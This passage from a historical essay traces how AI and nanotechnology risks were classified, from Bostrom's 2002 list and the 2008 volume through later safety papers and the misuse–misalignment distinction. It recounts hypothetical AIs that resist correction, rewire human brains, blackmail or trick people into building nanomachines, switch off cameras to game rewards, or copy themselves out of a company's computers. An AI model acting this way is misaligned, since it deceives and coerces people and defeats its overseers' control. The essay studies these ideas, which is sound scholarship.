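The conference also produced the expert survey whose extinction estimates appeared earlier. Sandberg and Bostrom circulated it informally among the participants and did not report how many answered. The speakers included specialists in asteroids, insurance, influenza and nuclear terrorism, so answers about AI or nanotechnology often came from people who worked on neither.

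The participants also estimated the chance of at least a million deaths and of at least a billion, again with two questions about nanotechnology and one about AI. The last column of the table is the median estimate for extinction divided by the median for at least a million deaths.

| Cause | A million deaths | A billion deaths | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 1 in 5 |
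| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 1 in 10 |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1 in 2 |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 1 in 15 |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1 in 1,200 |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 1 in 30 |

The ratios are rough, because the median participant for one question may not be the median participant for another. Beard and colleagues warn that combining group medians can give a different result from asking the group directly. Even so, AI stands out because its medians for a billion deaths and for extinction are the same. This suggests that participants expected a superintelligence that killed a billion people to go on to kill the rest. They thought nanotechnology weapons were more likely than AI to kill a million people, but no more likely to kill everyone.

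The survey answers show how participants divided the danger from nanotechnology between attack and accident, but participants gave only one figure for AI. A participant who put the chance of extinction at 4 per cent through a programming mistake and 1 per cent through deliberate misuse would have written 5 per cent, and so would one who thought the reverse. The answers therefore don't show whether these experts agreed with the book's decision to treat AI as an unintended consequence.

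The survey's wording may also have affected the estimates. Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned "unpacking bias", people's tendency to give a higher total when asked about the separate ways something could happen than when asked about the whole. Splitting nanotechnology into weapons and accidents could have raised its combined total. A similar split might have raised the figure for AI above 5 per cent, although nobody can tell by how much. The phrase "killed by superintelligent AI" is also narrow, since it would exclude people killed by a dictator or terrorist with the help of a less capable system.

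Two other questions also mixed accidents with attacks. "Engineered pandemic" describes where a virus comes from, so it includes both a deliberate release by a terrorist and a laboratory leak. "All nuclear wars" includes wars that start by mistake.

Participants could add risks and advise policymakers. Several added a totalitarian world government, and others mentioned climate disasters, asteroids and physics research, which had chapters in the book but no question in the survey. Some participants wanted to avoid funding nanotechnology, AI and cognitive enhancement, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure the technologies were in the right hands and that people understood the risks. This second group thus saw a need to guard against both misuse and mistakes, and the summary of their advice does not link one problem to AI and the other to nanotechnology.

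People remembered the survey's overall median of 19 per cent for human extinction much longer than the questions behind it. A forum post from 2018 or later, *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, uses it as the upper end of a range and describes it as what the survey's various risks give when "taken together". But participants estimated the overall risk separately, so the figure is not a sum of the others. Adding them would count nuclear wars twice, because the survey included them both on their own and among all wars.

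Beard and colleagues doubt that people surveyed at a conference answer independently of each other. They also found that every estimate of AI risk in their literature review relied at least partly on subjective opinion. Researchers can check opinions about asteroid risk against craters and telescope surveys, but they had nothing comparable for AI, so the way a question divided up the possibilities could influence the answer more.

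Some later surveys also did not specify the cause. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 responses had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The median matches the one from Oxford, but the question is broader, since it includes disempowerment, has no deadline of 2100 and does not require a superintelligence. Researchers could give the same answer whether they feared a dictator using obedient machines or machines outside anyone's control.

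## What the 2008 chapters on AI and nanotechnology say about accident and misuse

In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic placed Yudkowsky's chapter on AI under unintended consequences, and the chapter is mainly about mistakes. They placed Phoenix and Treder's chapter on nanotechnology under hostile acts. Phoenix and Treder feared war and dictatorship most, but several of the dangers they described involve no hostility.

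### How well-meaning people could build a harmful AI

In his chapter, Yudkowsky divided failed attempts at Friendly AI into technical and philosophical failures, a division he called informal and fuzzy. In a technical failure, the AI does not work as its builders expected because they have misunderstood their own code. In a philosophical failure, the builders try to build the wrong thing, so even a machine that worked perfectly would not help anyone. A single project can fail in both ways.

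Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a story about the US Army, which wanted a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it then classified all the remaining photographs correctly. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather. Testing it on the remaining photographs did not reveal the problem because they followed the same pattern.

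The story is probably an urban legend. Yudkowsky warned in a footnote that it might be, since he could find no first-hand report, but he added that failures of this type are still a major concern for people who build neural networks.

His other example came from Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wanted to give machines "unconditional love for all humans". Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability permanently into more intelligent machines, which would be rewarded when people were happy and penalised when people were not.

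Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would treat a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling human. If it did, a superintelligence might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* notes that he meant the question seriously, since he went on to describe how this could happen. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by doing what people want, so it behaves well. Nobody teaches it that molecular smiley faces don't count, because it cannot make any yet. By the time it can, it is cleverer than its programmers and may resist their corrections.

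Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence might know what its makers had meant and still not do it. An AI consists of its code, rather than receiving it as a set of instructions that it can hand back if they look wrong. It will care about its makers' intentions only if they have written code that makes it care, and they could get that code wrong too. If they told it to maximize their satisfaction with the code, it might rewrite their brains.

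Yudkowsky's example of philosophical failure was a group of programmers who build an AI to implement communism, libertarianism or another favourite political system. He noted that many of the first communists were honest, intelligent people who expected communism to make workers' lives easier and richer. They predicted this result and judged it good. A capable AI could correct the prediction, just as an AI built before Copernicus could have discovered that the Earth orbits the Sun. But if the programmers make communism itself the goal, the AI has no reason to reconsider when the prediction fails. In the terms Yudkowsky had used in 2001, they have turned a subgoal into a supergoal.

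This example is less clearly an accident than the tank story, because the programmers get the political system they wanted and impose it on everyone else. They resemble the founders of the repressive regime on Bostrom's 2002 list, except that they expect everybody to benefit. Yudkowsky wrote that people who cause huge catastrophes "need not be evil, or even unusually stupid".

He also expected people to have little time to notice a mistake. He compared a self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Suppose that each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements. A single improvement then produces a total of

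1 / (1 − 0.9994) ≈ 1,667

and the process dies out. If the average is 1.0006, as it was for fissions in Fermi's reactor, the process keeps growing until something else stops it. Fermi's team crossed that line by pulling out a control rod a little at a time, so slow and steady research might also lead to a sudden jump. Yudkowsky thought such a jump likely, but admitted that he had no confirmed theory from which to calculate it.

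### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard read a draft of the chapter and objected before the book appeared. In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), an email to several mailing lists, he complained that he had never proposed using a neural network like the army's. He expanded on this in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006). His proposal relied on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns what brings it rewards. He regarded this as a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, and accused Yudkowsky of confusing it with one simple kind of network. He added that even that kind can learn to tell a smiley face from a human face.

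He also found a contradiction in the example. Yudkowsky had assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to make a distinction any person can make.

Yudkowsky (2006) answered the next day that he had used the army's network only to illustrate a general problem with learning from examples, and that a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake with the same photographs. He thought the mistake looked stupid only to people who already knew what the programmers wanted.

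A day later, Hibbard (2006) asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. Hibbard argued that the neural network in Yudkowsky's tank example had only failed to recognise tanks. To show that reinforcement learning was dangerous in itself, Yudkowsky would need a machine that recognised people and their feelings as well as any human could, and harmed them anyway. Among the conditions Hibbard suggested for a fairer test was that the machine should count dead people as extremely unhappy, so that it gained nothing by killing unhappy people.

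Hibbard was right that the smiley face is a poor example, since an advanced machine could surely distinguish one from a person. But the contradiction he saw disappears if one part of the machine models the world and another part determines what counts as a reward. The machine could then distinguish smiley faces from people and still be rewarded for making smiley faces. Elsewhere in the chapter, Yudkowsky made fun of people who assume that a superintelligence would bake cheesecakes the size of cities because it could. Similarly, a machine could identify what people want without having a motive to provide it.

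By then Hibbard had already given up the idea that the machine's way of recognizing happiness should never change. In his newer design, the machine would keep learning what happiness looks like, and people's agreement would reinforce what it learned. Yudkowsky saw the same flaw in this design, because the machine might manufacture tiny speakers that say "Yes! Good job!" and count them as people agreeing.

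In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a different mistake. A machine rewarded for people's long-term satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the claim about smiley faces, which he now called moot. But his error resembles an example Yudkowsky gave in 2001, of an AI that alters people's brains to make them feel content. It is also hard to classify as one kind of failure or the other. The machine produces satisfaction, as its designer asked, so he seems to have asked for the wrong thing, but he could equally say that his code failed to capture what he meant by satisfaction. Yudkowsky himself thought the border between the two kinds of failure was thin.

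Neither man was defending a finished design. In his email, Yudkowsky conceded that his *Creating Friendly AI* was "a legitimate example of what not to do".

Hibbard and Yudkowsky also disagreed about where the main difficulty lay. Hibbard described his 2001 column as primarily about the political problem of safe AI. In it, he argued that giving human minds the power of superintelligence would be dangerous because people are selfish and do not love everyone. He wanted regulations requiring intelligent machines to love all humans. Yudkowsky therefore took his example of a technical mistake from someone at least as worried about what selfish people might do as about technical failure.

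### People with bad intentions in the AI chapter

Yudkowsky mentioned malicious people mainly in connection with nanotechnology. In one scenario in his chapter, a well-meaning international consortium develops molecular nanotechnology first. It prevents accidental releases of replicators quite easily and, "with much greater difficulty", sets up defences against malicious ones. This matches Bostrom's view in 2002 that accidents were the smaller worry. But the consortium fails to keep extremely powerful nanocomputers from spreading. Somebody uses one to build an AI by brute force, without understanding how to make it Friendly, and this mistake destroys humanity.

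He also wrote about "defectors", who ignore whatever safety measures other people have agreed on. He sorted the possible strategies by how much cooperation they need:

| Strategy | Who has to cooperate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local | One group with enough talent and money | Speed up a desirable technology |
| Majoritarian | Most voters, legislators or countries | Slow down a dangerous technology |
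| Unanimous | Everybody | Stop a technology completely |

Yudkowsky thought unanimous strategies, which need everyone to cooperate, were unworkable. A majoritarian strategy might work if most AIs were Friendly and could protect people from the few that were not, but it would fail if a single defector could cause a global catastrophe. He thought this was likely with AI, so he favoured a local strategy, in which one group makes sure that the first powerful AI is Friendly.

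In Yudkowsky's argument, the builder's motive hardly matters. A terrorist who builds an AI to kill everyone and a researcher who skips the safety work both produce an unfriendly AI, and only an earlier, Friendly one can reliably stop it. But for a slower and safer world, he mentioned that governments could make researchers publish their safety strategies, or punish those whose AIs did damage. These measures would work much better on careless researchers than on terrorists. He assumed that most researchers would not want to build an unfriendly AI.

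Yudkowsky's advice on which technology should come first also depended on what attackers could do. People who worry about nanotechnology usually want defences to arrive before weapons, but he doubted they would. Guns appeared centuries before bulletproof vests, armies used smallpox as a weapon before anyone had a vaccine, and no shield can yet stop a nuclear explosion. He therefore still preferred, as he had in 2001, that "Friendly AI precede nanotechnology". Bostrom's version of the argument left out the condition that the AI be Friendly.

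The heading "unintended consequences" therefore describes Yudkowsky's chapter accurately, partly because he never discussed a person who gets a superintelligence to do exactly what they want, and wants something terrible. The 2008 volume gives readers many reasons to distrust the machine itself, but almost no reason to distrust its owners. Bostrom had at least considered selfish or intolerant owners in 2002.

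### Phoenix and Treder's six dangers

Phoenix and Treder concentrated on the kind of desktop factory that Drexler had come to favour. They called it a "nanofactory" and expected it to be able to build more nanofactories. Phoenix calculated that making a product would take about 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, comparable to the energy needed to refine aluminium. A nanofactory that made its own solar collectors and chemical plants might be able to double the available manufacturing capacity in a few days. GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014) records his estimate that a factory able to copy itself in one day would multiply to about a billion factories in a month (2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion).

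In their chapter, Phoenix and Treder described three ways nanotechnology could lead to a catastrophe. It could make other dangerous technologies more powerful, provide new products whose danger would depend on how people used them, or start self-sustaining processes with destructive side effects. Each of these could happen with or without an enemy's involvement.

They then discussed six dangers:

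| Danger | How it could arise | Whether anyone intends harm |
|---|---|---|
| Global war | An arms race leads to a first strike, or automated forces start fighting by mistake | Often, but not always |
| Economic and social disruption | Automated production replaces most jobs in manufacturing, mining and transport | Usually not |
| Destructive global governance | One power disarms the rest and rules them, or cautious regulators hold humanity back | Sometimes |
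| Radically enhanced intelligence | Enhanced people keep their competitive drives, or an AI has badly chosen goals | Sometimes |
| Environmental damage | Huge solar collectors or waste heat upset the climate | Rarely |
| Ecophagy | Somebody releases replicators that eat the biosphere | Possibly |

War is the danger that best fits the book's heading. Phoenix and Treder thought a briefcase of small robotic weapons might kill a large share of the unprotected people in a stadium. They did not expect a nanotechnology arms race to have the kind of balance that had prevented nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Many countries could join the race, and inspectors would struggle to keep track of them because a smuggler could hide a starter nanofactory more easily than a stick of gum.

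People who buy nanofactories to make household goods could also make war more likely without intending to. If every country could make its own goods, countries would trade less and have less reason to stay on good terms. They might also fear war less if they could rebuild quickly afterwards.

Fear could lead to bad governance as much as ambition could. If everyone believes that the first country to develop nanofactories will immediately attack its rivals to keep its lead, a country that has just developed them and has not been attacked can conclude that it is first. It then has a reason to strike before its advantage disappears. If it wins, it may become a global dictatorship.

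Phoenix and Treder were unsure that any country would gain such a lead. They also warned that the argument for instability could itself do harm, because governments that accept it when it is wrong may launch unnecessary attacks.

Even a peaceful world authority might do permanent damage by restricting access to space so tightly that people never settled there. Its aim would be to keep dangerous weapons out of private hands, but the result could still be an existential disaster under Bostrom's definition.

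### Gray goo as a deliberate project

Phoenix and Treder concluded that molecular manufacturing posed no risk of creating gray goo by accident "at any point". Phoenix and Drexler had already argued in 2004 that factories do not need replicators. According to Phoenix and Treder, a machine could multiply in the wild only if it could copy itself, survive outdoors, move or drift around, find raw materials and turn them into parts and power, all while carrying a computer with its own complete blueprint. A nanofactory has almost none of these abilities.

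They knew of no reason why someone couldn't build such a machine on purpose. It would have no obvious commercial value and little military value, since weapons that do not replicate would usually work better. They thought its makers might be blackmailers, apocalyptic sects or "irresponsible hobbyists". The hobbyists are hard to place under either of the book's headings for human-caused risks, because they would release the replicators deliberately but might not mean to hurt anyone.

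The world would not necessarily need self-copying defenders to clean up afterwards. According to Phoenix and Treder, a clean-up robot would spend most of its time looking for replicators, and would find them more quickly where they were more common. A fixed number of robots would therefore destroy a fixed proportion of the replicators in each period. If N is the number of replicators, r their growth rate and c the rate at which the robots remove them, then

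dN/dt = (r − c)N

The chapter does not use the symbols c and r. If c is larger than r, the outbreak shrinks, unless replicators are so common that destroying them takes longer than finding them. The robots would therefore still need to start early.

Phoenix and Treder did not consider gray goo one of the main dangers. Their conference abstract, *Small Machines, Big Choices*, named the other five dangers and covered the rest with "and more". In 2014, according to GiveWell, Phoenix still thought that somebody would probably try to make gray goo eventually, but he was most worried about new weapons and arms races. He had also changed his mind about who should develop the technology. He now thought an open community of hobbyists and academics would be safer than a secret government project, because progress would be more gradual and would have no military component.

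### Weapons that go off by accident

Phoenix and Treder concluded that two risks were by far the largest, war fought with weapons from nanofactories and domination by governments that have them. They wrote that the probability of at least one of these by 2100 "appears to be high". Their ranking supports the editors' choice of heading, since both risks involve people using the technology against others.

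Phoenix and Treder's explanation of how nanotechnology weapons might kill everyone covers accidents as well as hostility. They thought the chance that at least one powerful owner would be insane was "not small". The chance that somebody would build devastating weapons and release them accidentally, perhaps because an automated system was too sensitive, was "also considerable". The chance that two rivals would escalate a conflict until one used a doomsday weapon was "non-zero". These phrases are too vague to rank the three possibilities, but Phoenix and Treder clearly did not treat accidents as a minor addition to attacks. Bostrom and Cirkovic quoted this passage in their introduction to the part on hostile acts, so they knew that the chapter was broader than the part's heading.

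An accidental release of weapons also differs from the gray goo accident, which Phoenix and Treder had dismissed because nobody would build a replicator by mistake. The weapons would already exist, because governments had built them to threaten each other, and a faulty sensor could set them off. The heading "hostile acts" still makes some sense for such an accident, as it does for nuclear war, if it refers to building the weapons.

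One of the chapter's main remedies is to limit such weapons to as few people and governments as possible, unless researchers find adequate defences. This remedy applies whatever the owners intend, because fewer owners would mean fewer who are insane, fewer faulty systems and fewer pairs of rivals. Phoenix and Treder also suggested giving ordinary users tiny ready-made blocks to assemble into products, instead of nanofactories, and leaving the most dangerous abilities out of the blocks.

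Phoenix and Treder thought molecular manufacturing might arrive before 2020 if somebody started a programme of $100 million to $1 billion around 2010. In 2014 Phoenix estimated that actual spending was about $1 million a year, unless a secret project existed. Their forecast therefore never had a fair test, but they were wrong to assume that interest in the technology would grow.

### When a mistaken AI builds nanotechnology

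Yudkowsky and the nanotechnology writers were partly worried about the same machines. In his chapter, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that thinks a million times as fast as a person, so that it would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. If it relied on people to carry out its orders, it could act only as fast as they did. Yudkowsky argued that it would therefore look for a faster way to act on the physical world, and that molecular nanotechnology was an obvious choice.

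He sketched one way it might get them:

1. The AI learns to predict how proteins fold, which was an unsolved problem when he wrote, and designs some that fit together into a simple machine.
2. It emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order and post them to customers.
3. It pays, blackmails or tricks somebody into mixing the contents of the vials.
4. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that takes instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.
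5. That machine builds a better one, and so on until the AI has full molecular nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky guessed that this route might take about a week. He stressed that he had made it up, and that a cleverer mind would find a better one. His argument therefore depends less on the exact steps than on the assumption that some quick route exists. If none does, people would have longer to notice that the AI had the wrong goals.

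The result would resemble the top extinction risk on Bostrom's 2002 list, since somebody or something uses nanotechnology to destroy the world. But the cause would be the fourth risk on that list, a mistake in a machine's goals. Nobody in the story needs to want the disaster. The AI does not hate anyone, but as Yudkowsky writes, "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". The programmers meant well, the laboratories were filling an order, and the person with the beaker may have thought the job was harmless.

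Phoenix and Treder barely considered an AI that could invent its own nanofactories. They noted that nanofactories would probably lead to advanced AI, and referred readers to Yudkowsky's chapter for the danger of unwisely chosen goals. They listed individuals, groups, corporations and nations as those who might gain the power to destroy humanity. Keeping nanofactories away from all of these would not stop such an AI.

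Some precautions against terrorists might still hinder the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario. In their chapter on biosecurity, Nouri and Chyba discussed automatic checks on the DNA sequences that customers send to laboratories, meant to stop people who want to make dangerous germs. The same checks could catch the AI's order in the second step of the scenario, if the laboratories knew what to look for. Yudkowsky would have expected the AI to try another route.

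## Did these classifications produce the misuse–misalignment distinction?

There is little evidence that Bostrom's 2002 list or the 2008 volume produced the distinction between misuse and misalignment that researchers now commonly use to divide the risks of AI. Both drew a similar line between nanotechnology and superintelligence. Later researchers took ideas about machines with mistaken goals from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but the best-known papers on accidents and malicious use in AI do not credit either classification for separating the two.

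### What would count as influence

The best evidence of influence would be a later author who cites one of the early classifications as a reason for dividing AI risk into misuse and misalignment. Shared authors would be weaker evidence, because they would show only that the idea could have travelled. Shared wording would be weaker still unless it were unusual, and "accident" and "misuse" are ordinary words. The evidence would also have to favor the early lists over other possible sources, since engineers and biologists also separate accidents from attacks.

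The early lists gave each of two technologies one main kind of danger, while the modern distinction separates two dangers of AI. Someone therefore had to extend the early writers' concern about malicious users from nanotechnology to AI. Bostrom came close in 2002 when he described owners who rule the world through a superintelligence, but he listed them under totalitarian government. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter has almost nothing about such people.

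### Bostrom's later classifications

In 2013 Bostrom moved further away from treating intent as the main difference between the two technologies. His old definition of a bang had mentioned accidents and deliberate acts of destruction. He replaced that category with "human extinction", which requires only that humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity, so none of his definitions mentioned intent any longer. He still wrote that the consequences of our growing powers could be "intended and unintended", but he didn't use that distinction to classify risks.

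In chapter 9 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom separated human from machine sources of trouble. He borrowed the principal–agent problem from economics, in which one person, the principal, relies on an agent whose interests may differ. This problem arises twice when someone pays for a superintelligence to be built. The sponsor relies on developers, who may put their own interests first, and the developers rely on the machine, which may not do what they want. Employers have long experience of the first problem. Bostrom called the second "the control problem", and a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies treats it as the chapter's real subject.

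The scheme's uncontrolled machine is what people now call misalignment, but its disloyal developer is not misuse in today's sense. A dictator who sponsors a superintelligence faces the same two problems as a charity, and solving both gives him what he wants. The scheme also doesn't cover a stranger who obtains a finished system and uses it to attack someone.

Bostrom came closer to the modern distinction in an interview, where he said that people can misuse AI, as they can other technologies, but that a very advanced AI could also, in a manner of speaking, misuse itself. On this view, only misalignment is peculiar to AI. That fits the reading of his 2002 list in which a replicator is a tool and a superintelligence is an agent, but he did not present the remark as a development of the list.

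By 2019, Bostrom was sorting dangers by cause. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom imagined a world where anybody could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not watch everyone closely enough to prevent it, and a few people, whom he called "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too.

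These people closely resemble the "person of malicious intent" in his 2002 nanotechnology entry. That entry also covered arms races, which Bostrom now discussed separately as the danger of weapons that favour whoever strikes first. He added technologies with a hidden risk. The forum post *Civilizational vulnerabilities* explains that he meant disasters that come from bad luck, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet, rather than from a failure to cooperate.

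The 2019 paper cannot be the source of the modern distinction, because other researchers had already written about accidents and malicious use in AI by then. But Bostrom may have tended to sort by cause when he included disasters well short of extinction. In the 2019 paper, he counted civilization as devastated if 15 per cent of the world's population died, or if world output fell by more than half for over a decade. The 2008 volume also had a low threshold and sorted by cause. When he wrote about existential risk itself, in 2002 and 2013, he sorted by outcome.

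### Accidents in 2016

The paper that did most to define accidents in AI came from people who built such systems. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They divided accidents by the point at which the design had gone wrong, and used an imaginary office-cleaning robot as their example:

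- The designer may give the robot the wrong objective. If it earns a reward for an office with no visible mess, it might switch off its own cameras.
- The designer may know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. Nobody wants the robot to ask about every object before throwing it away.
- The objective may be right, but the robot may learn badly. It might try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket, or use habits from the office on a factory floor where they are dangerous.

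A robot with the wrong objective is a small-scale version of Bostrom's fourth bang, a badly programmed superintelligence. If it is rewarded only for moving a box, it may break a vase in its path, because doing so doesn't reduce its reward. Amodei and his co-authors cited Bostrom's 2014 book for scenarios about superintelligent agents with the wrong objectives, and Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter for concerns about the long-term effects of powerful AI. But they thought researchers could discuss accidents without such extreme scenarios, and that using them might make the discussion too speculative.

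The documented influence therefore concerns mistaken goals. The paper gives misuse one line near the end, in a list of related topics that also includes privacy, fairness and security. It calls misuse "abuse" and cites a 2015 open letter about autonomous weapons. Its 170 references do not include Bostrom's 2002 paper, Joy's article or anything on molecular nanotechnology.

The words "accidents" and "abuse" also appear in the title of the Foresight Institute's 1991 chapter, but without a citation this is only a resemblance. Amodei and colleagues gave a simpler explanation when they wrote that accidents of this kind arise "in almost any engineering discipline".

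The classification in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was still being discussed in 2024, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* called it "commonly cited" and tested three of the problems against real cases. If any text fixed the idea of an AI accident for people who work on machine learning, it is more likely to be the original paper than a list from 2002.

### Malicious use in 2018

Two years later, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) observed that AI safety researchers studied unintended harm, and said they would instead study "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". This is the modern distinction between misuse and misalignment, though they did not name it, and both categories concern AI.

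"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) both use a cleaning robot as an example. In the 2018 paper, somebody hides a bomb in a robot of the same make as those at a finance ministry. It follows the ministry's robots into a lift and cleans alongside them until it recognizes the minister, then approaches her and explodes. In the 2016 paper, a robot breaks a vase because its designer left vases out of its objective. Together, the papers show that the same kind of machine can be dangerous through misuse or flawed design. The early lists did not show both dangers for either nanotechnology or superintelligence.

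Most of the dangers in the 2018 paper are much smaller than Bostrom's. Criminals, for example, have to choose between sending crude emails to millions of people and writing a convincing one to a single victim. AI could let them write a convincing email to each of those millions. Brundage and his co-authors considered only technologies that existed or might plausibly exist within five years, so superintelligence was mostly outside their scope.

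They returned to it briefly in the conclusion. They noted that others had published a great deal about accidents with highly capable AI, but that people might also hack such a system to give it dangerous goals, or build one with such goals from the start. They called this a "just add your own goals" property. The bangs on Bostrom's 2002 list don't include this case, in which somebody deliberately gives a powerful machine a destructive goal. The only work by Bostrom in their references is his 2014 book, which they cited in this conclusion.

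The term "misuse" still had no settled meaning. Brundage and colleagues mentioned "unintentional forms of AI misuse such as algorithmic bias", much as Bostrom had written of the "accidental misuse" of nanotechnology. Careful authors would probably not have used the word this way sixteen years later if the early lists had fixed today's terms.

The personal connections are much stronger than the citations. The paper grew out of a workshop on "bad actor risks" in Oxford in February 2017, which Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute helped organize. Seven of the 26 authors listed the institute as an affiliation. Drexler, who was also at the institute by then, attended the workshop, and the authors thanked him and Bostrom for their help. But the workshop followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so nobody can tell from the paper whether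 Drexler brought up nanotechnology.

The later papers also share authors. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both the 2016 paper on accidents and the 2018 paper on attacks. Allan Dafoe and Sebastian Farquhar, two of the seven from Bostrom's institute, later helped write Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on misuse and misalignment.

### Errors and terrors

The citations show one route from the early texts to a classification of AI risks, through one of Bostrom's critics. Torres, who had complained that the 2002 paper said little about malicious agents, proposed a division between "errors" and "terrors", terms Rees had used. Turchin and Denkenberger then applied this division to AI alone in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*.

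They found that two categories were not enough. Some people, such as company owners who put profit before safety, knowingly accept a small risk of disaster for their own gain. Arms races involve many agents, none of whom may want the result. A sufficiently advanced AI becomes an agent itself. To cover these cases, they used a table with ten columns, including "human error", "human terror", "non-aligned AI" and "AI aligned with malevolent humans". They crossed these with the power of the AI, from today's systems to one that has spread through the galaxy.

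This article is the nearest thing to a documented link between these classifications and the misuse–misalignment distinction, but it appeared too late to have produced the distinction. It cites a 2018 account of a fatal self-driving car crash, so it is later than the 2016 paper on accidents. It also describes a 2015 taxonomy in which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy separated external causes of dangerous AI, whether intentional, accidental or environmental, from internal ones. Yampolskiy had therefore already used intent to divide the risks of AI.

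The table below sets out the early texts that these three works cite, and what for.

| Work | How it divides the risks | Early and related texts cited |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Accidents, with "abuse" as a neighbouring topic | Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and Bostrom's 2014 book, for concerns about advanced AI |
| Brundage and colleagues | Intentional harm, as opposed to the unintended harm that AI safety studies | Bostrom's 2014 book, in a conclusion about highly capable AI |
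| Turchin and Denkenberger | Human error, human terror and eight other categories | Bostrom's 2002 paper, for existential risk in general; Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, for how AI might develop; Torres, for errors and terrors |

None of them cites the 2002 list for its contrast between nanotechnology and superintelligence, or the 2008 volume for its headings.

### How people divide AI risk now

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify the risks from AI that matches or exceeds 99 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They group together risks that call for similar remedies, and one test they use is which actor, if any, has bad intent.

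| Area | What happens | Main driver | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to cause harm, against the developer's wishes | A hostile user | Keep dangerous abilities from people who would abuse them |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | A hostile AI | Train it better, and limit what it can do if the training fails |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realizing it | A complicated world | Testing and other ordinary safety engineering |
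| Structural risks | Several people, organizations or AIs cause harm together, and no single one is at fault | Incentives and culture | New norms and institutions |

They warn that this is "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and leave some things out. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers, which would be both misuse and misalignment. In such cases they would use the remedies for both.

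The headings of the 2008 volume were based only on people's intentions, but Shah and colleagues also count the AI's. They would call a superintelligence that killed everyone on purpose an adversary. They want developers to limit a possibly misaligned AI's access and monitor it constantly, as a company would with an employee it does not trust. This moves misalignment some way from the volume's "unintended consequences" towards its "hostile acts".

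Their definition of misalignment depends on what the AI knows, with "knows" used very broadly to include learned biases. Under this definition, Bostrom's machine is misaligned if it turns the solar system into a calculating device knowing that nobody wanted this, but it has made a mistake if it somehow doesn't know. Bostrom's entry covers both cases because the only error it mentions is the programmer's.

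Shah and his co-authors leave mistakes out of their paper because, they argue, ordinary engineering can make very severe ones unlikely. Bostrom ranked gray goo below deliberate misuse for much the same reason. This is the closest parallel between the two arguments, but an engineer could easily reach the same conclusion without having read about replicators. Shah and his co-authors also leave new risks from superintelligence to future work, which sets aside much of what worried Bostrom in 2002.

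The meaning of "accident" has narrowed. In 2016 it included an AI with the wrong objective. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates accidents from both misuse and misalignment, and compares accidents to the loss of the Mariner 1 spacecraft through a missing hyphen. Misalignment therefore seems more like a category that people have since taken out of the accident half of the early lists than a new name for that half.

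The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It still counts loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. This is closer to the 2008 volume, which placed its AI chapter among the unintended consequences.

An online AI safety textbook uses Bostrom's work without taking this distinction from it. Its section on *Risk Decomposition* first classifies risks by who is responsible, into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. It then classifies them by how bad the result would be, and reproduces Bostrom's 2013 diagram of scope and severity. The textbook uses Bostrom for outcomes, which are mostly what he had classified.

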